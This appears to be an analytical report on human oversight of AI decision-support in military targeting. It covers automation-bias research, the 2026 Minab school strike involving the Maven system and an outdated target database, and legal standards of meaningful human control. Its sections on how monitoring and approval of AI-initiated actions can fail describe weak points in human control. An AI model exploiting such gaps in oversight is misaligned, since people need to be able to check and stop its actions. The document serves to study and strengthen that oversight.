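Explanations often make people more willing to accept a program's advice without making them better at judging it, even though seeing the program's reasons could help them notice bad ones. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy any more than seeing only the AI's confidence did.

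Professionals can be misled too. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, some of them plainly irrelevant, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

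Explanations work better when they make checking easier. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving mazes with an AI's help accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation let them spot a mistake quickly. For a target nomination, the equivalent would be a link to the original image with its date and location. A fluent paragraph about why the building is probably a headquarters takes longer to check and may persuade people without helping them find errors.

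The evidence on remedies in general is also mixed. Among the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about trained staff officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs get people to verify the output themselves.

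### Checking that is independent

A reviewer can catch errors only if they have information that could reveal them. In a hypothetical example, software produces 1,000 target nominations, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors finds 16 and misses four.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from database records that the reviewer also reads. If a record lists a former barracks as still in military use, for example, the software and the reviewer will make the same mistake. The reviewer catches none of these ten errors and eight of the other ten, so 12 remain. A reviewer who caught all of the other ten would still miss these ten.

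Adding another reviewer who reads the same record helps little. If she also catches 80% of the errors that don't come from the record, the number left falls from 12 to 10.4 on average. A much less skilled reviewer could do better by ignoring the record and looking at recent pictures. If he caught only half of the 12 errors, six would be left. Outdated records are a practical concern. One apparently existed for the site of the Minab school, though that alone doesn't show how far officers relied on Maven before the strike.

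Reviewers also need time. Ten people working round the clock for one day have a total of 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. If they work eight-hour shifts, they have 4.8 minutes for each nomination, and if two people must review every nomination separately, they have 2.4 minutes for each review. Finding a recent picture and comparing it with the record could easily take longer.

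A stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better, because he may also reject correct nominations. If he wrongly rejects 2% of the 980 correct nominations, he loses about 20 of them while catching 16 errors. Rejecting a correct nomination may leave a launcher free to fire, although many commanders would accept that risk to avoid hitting civilians.

More accurate software may make the reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. But better software can still leave fewer errors overall. If two of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and a complacent reviewer catches 20% of the errors, 1.6 remain on average, fewer than the four that a careful reviewer leaves when 20 are wrong.

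### When person and machine do better together

A person and a machine can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes and the person can usually tell which of them is right. In the earlier example, the program is right 90% of the time, the officer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the officer always knew whom to believe when they disagreed, the pair would be right 98% of the time, failing only when both were wrong. To beat the program's 90%, he has to choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements. If he chose correctly in 80% of them, the pair would be right 92.8% of the time.

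The advantage disappears if the officer makes every mistake the program makes and some of his own. The program is then right whenever they disagree, so he can do no better than accept its answer every time. This is more likely if he sees only the data the program uses than if he has also spoken to a patrol near the building.

Researchers don't always test for this advantage. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether people do better with AI than without it. If the officer and program together are right 86% of the time, they pass that test but do worse than the program alone. The Air Force's first DASH sprint also compared crews with and without software, so it could not show whether the crews improved on what the software would have done alone.

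In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense, because people who are good at a task are probably also better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

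Dividing the work between people and AI can also help. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system scored breast X-rays for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read them. The radiologists found 29% more cancers than under standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that AI can direct scarce expert attention to where it is most useful, on a task with plentiful data and answers that doctors can later confirm. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists and AI together did better than AI would have alone.

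Image-based target nomination resembles breast screening in that analysts can check many of the labels. But an enemy may disguise targets to fool the software, and a strike may bury the evidence of what a building contained, whereas later tests can usually establish whether a patient has cancer. A military trial would therefore need cases with known answers, and would have to compare staff alone, software alone and staff using the software. If the software and the database shared an error in some of those cases, the trial would also show whether staff can find mistakes that the screen doesn't reveal.

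## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during the school week. US records apparently still described the site as a military facility. Because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, much of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials.

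### The site and the attack

The building once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. The Associated Press concluded from satellite images that the Iranians had fenced the building off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a later Bloomberg account that dates the walls and separate entrances to about 2017. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly painted structures, a football field and assembly areas. The school also had a public website. The Business Standard's *Visual Investigation*, a Reuters report, describes a version archived in 2025 with photographs of girls and the same coloured walls.

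The most detailed reconstruction of the attack comes from a fact-finding mission of three independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Its investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks.

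Counts of the dead differ, and none is final. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The prosecutor's breakdown of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155, not 156. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, used the same figure in March. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175, which Reuters could not confirm. Bloomberg wrote in June of nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. Most counts of the children are close together, although Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva claimed that 150 pupils had died. Foreign reporters could not easily check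 these figures because they need explicit permission to work outside Tehran, according to an AFP story on SpaceWar.

### What officials told Bloomberg

Bloomberg published two long reports on the Pentagon's inquiry, in June and September. Its sources, almost all anonymous, were people familiar with the inquiry, including some who took part in it.

According to sources in the Los Angeles Times' June report, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the US develops targets, and the remark never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

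The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name the sites that forces must not attack. A school recorded in MIDB as a base could therefore be missing from the no-strike list.

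The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial imagery had shown the football field since 2018. Either the official imagery was older than reported, or it showed the changes and nobody recognized them as signs of a school.

The September report also covers the days just before the war. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before the operation, so staff had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff ran the Minab site through the Maven Smart System with the others, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said that some personnel at US Central Command, which runs operations against Iran, trusted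 Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. If so, this was automation bias, in the form of an error of omission.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. According to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, an official who worked on the inquiry told Bloomberg that they had been sure of their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too sure.

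The Pentagon also employs specialists who estimate the risk to civilians and suggest ways to reduce it. Officials said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, so a full team might not have reviewed it either.

None of these accounts says that an AI system chose the school on its own. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was helping to generate and prioritize targets in the campaign, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to strike. Maven may have raised the site's priority, but this is an inference that can't be confirmed without the logs that investigators examined, which the Pentagon has not released.

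### Replies from Palantir and the Pentagon

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Maven invented a false target, but not to the charge that officers misunderstood what Maven would check. That charge depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told officers in training, which Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed, does not cover.

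President Trump first blamed Iran and suggested that other countries have Tomahawks, though Iran is not known to have any. Hindustan Times reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. Hegseth said that the US would "never target civilian targets". Cooper ordered an investigation under an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted it in April. On 19 May, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. In July, Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon still says the incident is under investigation.

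### The UN mission's conclusion

On 17 September the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The mission found that the US acted recklessly, meaning that it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. It did not find that the US knew the building was a school. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, adds that the US relied on unverified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. That would be a separate mistake from the outdated record, and the claim needs confirmation.

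Some of the mission's evidence is second-hand. The mission relied partly on media reports about the preliminary American inquiry to attribute the strike to the US (MyJoyOnline, *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*). It also cited civil society organizations that considered failed verification and outdated intelligence the most likely cause (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission's report and the press accounts therefore support each other less than two separate investigations would. The evidence that the missiles were aimed at the building is stronger because it includes the pattern of impacts and survivors' testimony.

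The US rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that the US had left the Human Rights Council because of the council's bias and that it gave the findings no credibility. Neither disputed specific evidence about the school in the statements quoted in the press.

The finding of recklessness may be compatible with what officials told Bloomberg, even though people who are confident that a building is a base are not aware of a substantial risk that it is a school. If each of 1,000 records has a 99% chance of being right, a commander can reasonably feel sure of any one of them and should still expect about ten errors. Commanders who knew how poor the database was had reason to expect errors somewhere on the list. It is harder to say whether that kind of awareness is enough for recklessness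 in law.

### Where the uncertainty was lost

In 2019, someone recorded a doubt about the site, but it was lost because it stayed in a separate tool. It was lost again each time a later reviewer looked at the building and left the database unchanged. This all happened years before anyone ran the site through Maven for this operation.

After that, the classification could look as reliable as any other. If one site in 50 changes its use each year, a record that was right when last checked has about a 13% chance of being wrong seven years later, while a record checked last month is almost certainly still right. A reviewer who sees only "Revolutionary Guard facility" can't tell the two apart. The Minab reviewers would have learned more from the date of the last check than from another signature by someone reading the same entry.

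Maven's part in this is less clear. It draws on more than 150 data inputs. If the tool containing the analyst's remark was not one of them, Maven may have had no data that contradicted the record, and improving the model could not fix that. If the tool was one of them, Maven had the warning but did not alert anyone to it.

The expectation that Maven would catch old intelligence did further damage by removing a reason to check for it. Some personnel thought the software was checking the intelligence, while Palantir considered that the government's job, so possibly nobody was doing it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September gave a related warning that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

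### Would a slower process have caught the error?

The site's history suggests that more time alone would not have been enough to correct the error, which went uncorrected for about seven years, through several reviews that had no opening-day deadline. Staff working without Maven would have started from the same database, and the analyst's remark would still have been in a tool that did not send information to that database.

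A similar mistake happened long before Maven. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but US databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike, but it went ahead.

The best counterargument is that a slower process leaves time for steps that planners skip in a rush. One such step is target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. US doctrine makes it optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone vetted this one. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel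 at the Pentagon, pointed out that haste is harder to excuse for planned targets than in an emergency. Buildings don't move, so waiting a day to check one again would usually have little downside.

Slowing down has limits, because checking a target database properly takes a very long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence took more than a year to update several thousand old target records there. If it had updated 3,000 records in exactly a year, 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken four months at the same pace.

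But one person could have caught the mistake at Minab without a full update, by looking at a recent picture and asking whether a base would have a football field and murals. At five minutes a target, ten analysts could have checked 1,000 targets this way in a little over eight hours, provided they had the pictures. Even the compressed schedule of a few days probably had room for that. The Minab school was easy to recognize, and the same check would have missed a school with no playground or a clinic in an ordinary office building.

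A slower process would probably have caught the error only if somebody had used the extra time to consult a source other than the database, and a faster process with the same check might have caught it too. Speed still affects the total number of mistakes. If 1% of records are wrong and nobody catches them, a staff that can approve only 100 targets will hit one wrong site, while a staff that approves 1,000 will hit ten. The slower staff avoids the extra nine errors only if it never reaches the other 900 targets, or if it corrects the records first.

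Software could also do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing each site with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

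These functions, like a second reviewer, would help only if they used information from outside the original record. They would also have to limit false alarms, though a team could handle a fair number. If they flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, checking those 50 for half an hour each would take 25 hours. The Pentagon could test the functions by running them on the February target list, with the Minab record as it stood before the strike, to see whether they flag the Minab site and how many others they flag.

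## Human control and the law when facts are in doubt

People reviewed and approved the Minab target, so they controlled the strike at least formally. Whether that was enough depends on what control means, and governments and campaigners use several competing terms for it. The law of armed conflict instead sets rules for what attackers must find out before they strike and what they must do if doubt remains, whatever equipment they use.

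### Standards of human control

A person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" only monitors and can stop it. The two arrangements differ most when nobody responds. An unanswered nomination goes no further if approval is required, but the action goes ahead if the person is only monitoring.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has used that phrase since 2012, but the directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, and that such judgment differs from manual control. On that view, a captain who sets his ship's defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles exercises judgment when he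 switches them on.

Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control," which Article 36, a British group, popularized in 2013. No treaty defines it. Most versions require the person to understand the system's limits, have enough information about the particular target, and have the time and authority to refuse. The phrase began in debates about autonomous weapons, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, also apply it to decision support and want the person to serve as a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors.

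The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "controllability", a newer American term, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

Suppose software identifies a building as a command post with 94% confidence. An officer approves the strike after eight seconds, without opening the pictures or reports the software used.

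| Standard | Does the approval meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | A person approved the action |
| Human on the loop | Yes | A person could have stopped it |
| Controllability | Probably | Staff can watch the results and correct the software |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Unclear | The directive sets no minimum and covers only weapon systems |
| Meaningful human control | No, on most versions | He had too little information to find a mistake |

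Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, made the same point at the September congressional hearing that Oliverio reported on: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

But eight seconds might be reasonable if an imagery analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer had each spent an hour on the nomination and the approving officer knew it. A commander can't repeat all of his staff's work, so it makes more sense to apply the standard to the whole staff and ask whether anyone with the power to stop the strike looked at evidence that could have shown it was a mistake. The Minab reviewers may have had more than eight seconds, but they would still fail this test if everything they looked at came from the same old record.

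Reports from Gaza describe something close to the eight-second case. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which an unnamed Israeli source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The same reports put the system's error rate at about 10%. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be errors, and checking their sex would catch only the women among those 100. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

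Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes with the task from time pressure that commanders create. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and nobody can lengthen that time. AI might detect the launch sooner, but somebody would have to check the warning, since acting on a false one could start a nuclear war. If the AI saves three minutes and checking its output takes five, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

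The pressure in Gaza, by contrast, reportedly came from superiors, who could have relieved it by asking for fewer targets. Target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, all of which staff had to review, and one source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

### Four legal rules about doubt

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules apply to every attack, whether or not it involves AI.

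Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

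Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains about whether that person is one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for places normally used by civilians and names schools and houses as examples. The treaty doesn't give a percentage for how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain takes the rule on persons to apply only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

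The third rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It applies even when the target is certainly military. Suppose a program gives a 90% chance that a building is a headquarters, where a strike would kill two civilians nearby, and a 10% chance that it is a block of flats, where a strike would kill the 40 people inside. The average is 5.8 deaths (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40), but software that displayed only this figure would combine two separate legal questions. Lawyers usually weigh the two civilian deaths under proportionality, and treat the chance that the building is a block of flats under the rules on verification and doubt.

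Courts judge all these decisions by what the attacker could have known at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he had honestly thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. Later courts have required more than honesty. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

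The phrase "reasonable use" means that the officer who approved in eight seconds can't defend himself by saying that the screen showed only a label and a score, because the pictures were a click away. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

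Amoroso and colleagues also argue that a military which uses a system with a known 10% error rate breaks the law, because it accepts that it will almost certainly attack people it is not allowed to attack. As stated, that argument would rule out any long campaign, since even a very accurate staff will make some mistakes. The law does not forbid every such campaign. The stronger charge is that the military did not make feasible checks that would have removed many of the errors.

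### Whom the rules bind

More than 170 states, including Britain and most of NATO, have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran have not. Many of the same rules also exist in customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and which binds all of these states.

| Rule | States in the treaty | The United States |
|---|---|---|
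| Feasible precautions, including verification | Bound by Article 57 | Accepts a duty to take feasible precautions |
| Civilian status in case of doubt | Bound by Articles 50 and 52, subject to statements such as Britain's | Long denied that custom includes this presumption; changed its manual in 2023 |
| Proportionality | Bound by Articles 51 and 57 | Accepts it as custom |
| Legal review of new weapons | Bound by Article 36 | Reviews weapons under its own policy |

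The guidance in the second row changed in July 2023. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American guidance closer to the treaty, though the manual is easier to change.

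These differences matter when allies share software. NATO has adopted Maven, so a British officer and an American one might apply different rules about doubt to the same target nomination. The programmer who decides when the screen shows a warning could build in one country's rule without knowing about the other.

The rules bind states and other parties to a conflict, and Article 57 applies to whoever plans or decides on an attack. Its duties don't pass to the company that supplies the software. Criminal law is narrower. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers intentional attacks on civilians and attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause clearly excessive harm. An officer who carelessly trusts a bad target nomination may therefore put his state in breach of the law without committing a crime the court could try. The UN mission's finding on Minab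 rested on recklessness, and lawyers dispute how far recklessness is enough for a conviction.

### Whether a confidence score counts as verification

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, commissioned a study of military decision support from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In its observations on the study, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that software can help commanders assess all the available information, as the law expects. But it says that people must make the legal determinations themselves, and that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

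That seems right for most targets, because a score only summarizes evidence the system already has, while verifying means looking for something that could show the evidence is wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated program rates each of a staff's 1,000 planned targets at 95%, so about 50 are wrong. If checking a recent picture takes five minutes per target and exposes half of these errors, the staff could avoid about 25 wrongful strikes with 83 hours of work. That check is feasible when the staff has days to prepare and the targets are buildings, and a high score doesn't justify skipping it.

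The answer changes when time is short through no fault of the commander. A ship's crew with 40 seconds to stop an incoming missile may have little to go on except the software's classification. Acting on it could be all that is feasible, provided the navy has tested the system against that sort of threat. The same 95% score could satisfy the law on the ship but not in the planning room, so nobody can set a single lawful threshold.

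Better tools can expand the duty to check because they make more checks feasible. States have no general obligation to buy the best software, much as they have none to buy only precision-guided bombs. But once a headquarters has a tool that finds the latest picture of a site in a minute, it is hard to argue that looking at the picture was not feasible.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to check targets or to approve more of them. If preparing a target used to take 60 minutes and now takes ten, a staff could spend five more minutes verifying it and still work four times as fast. A commander who uses all the saved time to approve more targets has caused his own shortage of time for verification. What is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations, so he could argue that speed was essential. That argument is plausible if enemy launchers are about to fire, but much less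 so if the target is a building that has stood for ten years.

If a program flags contradictory evidence and a commander ignores it, he can't later claim that he didn't know. Some officers might therefore prefer fewer warnings, and staffs might avoid good tools. The test of reasonable use helps counter this, since a court can ask why a headquarters switched off an available warning.

### Legal review of software that is not a weapon

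Article 36 of the treaty requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. Whether this covers decision support is unsettled. On a narrow reading, decision support is exempt because the software itself injures nobody, and armies have never submitted maps or binoculars for legal review. On a broader reading, it is covered because a system that selects which buildings commanders consider attacking changes the method of warfare, even though a missile does the damage. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing at least the decision-support systems integral to attacks.

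The broader reading is more persuasive for software like Maven than for software that schedules fuel deliveries. A review is meant to find out before use whether a system's normal operation will lead to unlawful attacks, and software that recommends targets can lead to them. Reviewing such software would still be difficult. A lawyer can review a shell once, but a supplier may update a language model every few weeks, and the same model may summarize reports in one office and flag targets in another.

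American policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the scrutiny a product gets depends heavily on whether it counts as a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that covers only counter-drone equipment. Under the order, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. But a faulty sensor, like a faulty gun, can cause the wrong aircraft to be shot down.

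### American rules and what they leave out

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI, does not cover decision support as such because it expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its glossary classifies a weapon that points out potential targets to its operator as semi-autonomous. The directive therefore covers this function when it is built into a missile launcher, but not when it runs on a headquarters server with no weapon attached.

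Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. Because of the exclusion, the Pentagon can replace the language model in a headquarters system without going through that process. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals either, but they do need rigorous testing and interfaces that operators can readily understand.

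Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 apply to all its AI, including decision support. They require AI to be traceable and reliable, among other things. A 2021 memo turned them into six broader tenets, but it does not have the force of a department instruction. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office asked officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions, how they followed the tenets. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three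 didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its account appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from a human in the loop, who initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

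The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any.

The danger depends largely on which actions the AI would initiate. Sending a drone to take another look at a building without asking first may prevent a mistake, but sending a strike order unless somebody objects is far more dangerous. If the software initiates 100 actions an hour, the person monitoring it has 36 seconds on average to review each one, and any action that person misses goes ahead. Bloomberg's account does not show whether the doctrine distinguishes between these cases.

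On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that introduced "controllability". It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this obscure policy became the centre of an argument in Washington.

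No published update was known by early December. Oliverio's report on the congressional hearing of 16 September, two weeks after the deadline, still cited the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It has been quicker to create new organizations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan for a new drone command to start work by October 2027.

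Two other parts of the June memorandum could matter more for decision support than the update. One orders a governance policy for AI in all national security systems, which would include headquarters software. The other rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, along with its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it. This restriction was one of the few American rules aimed directly at decision support in targeting.

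Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). In late November, negotiators were still working on the final text (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

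### Britain, NATO and international talks

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase as flexible as the American one. Decision support falls under a broader set of instructions on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies across defence, including to planning and intelligence software. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks but doesn't specify how long an officer must look at a target nomination or what he must see.

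NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and human accountability. They apply to AI applications generally, so they cover decision support. But they are political commitments, and each member applies them under its own law.

The longest-running UN talks on military AI do not cover decision support. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, and its mandate runs to the end of 2026. Its draft text concerns weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention, so it excludes systems that need an officer's approval, no matter how quickly the officer gives it. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a separate resolution on other military uses of AI, which affirmed that international law applies to them and asked the Secretary-General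 to collect states' views.

Decision support gets more attention in voluntary processes. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that expressly includes decision-support systems and under which states should train personnel to avoid automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same year. About 60 states supported the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which also covers decision support and provides for appropriate human involvement. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of 85 countries signed that summit's declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

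### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon's position is that existing law is sufficient. An official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. The duties to verify a target and to spare civilians apply whatever the technology, and what counts as "feasible" changes as tools improve, without new rules. Rules specific to AI would need a definition of decision support, and a broad one might include a spreadsheet. The rules could also be out of date within a year or two, and they would restrain only the states that accept them.

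The officer who approved in eight seconds seems to have violated existing law, at least if he had time to look and nobody else had checked. Amoroso and colleagues agree that current law can be read to require meaningful human control over decision support. But they want a treaty or, failing that, changes to national doctrine and military manuals, because they think the pursuit of speed is eroding that control.

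One reason to agree with them is that the law is mostly applied after a strike, when somebody has to investigate and the evidence usually belongs to the military that carried it out. Before the strike, operators also have an incentive to follow the software even when they doubt it. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the software.

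The reasonable-commander test could also weaken over time. Judges and investigators judge what is reasonable partly by what commanders usually do. If every headquarters approves nominations in 20 seconds, an officer who does the same will look normal, even if the practice would have seemed reckless ten years earlier. A written minimum would not change with common practice.

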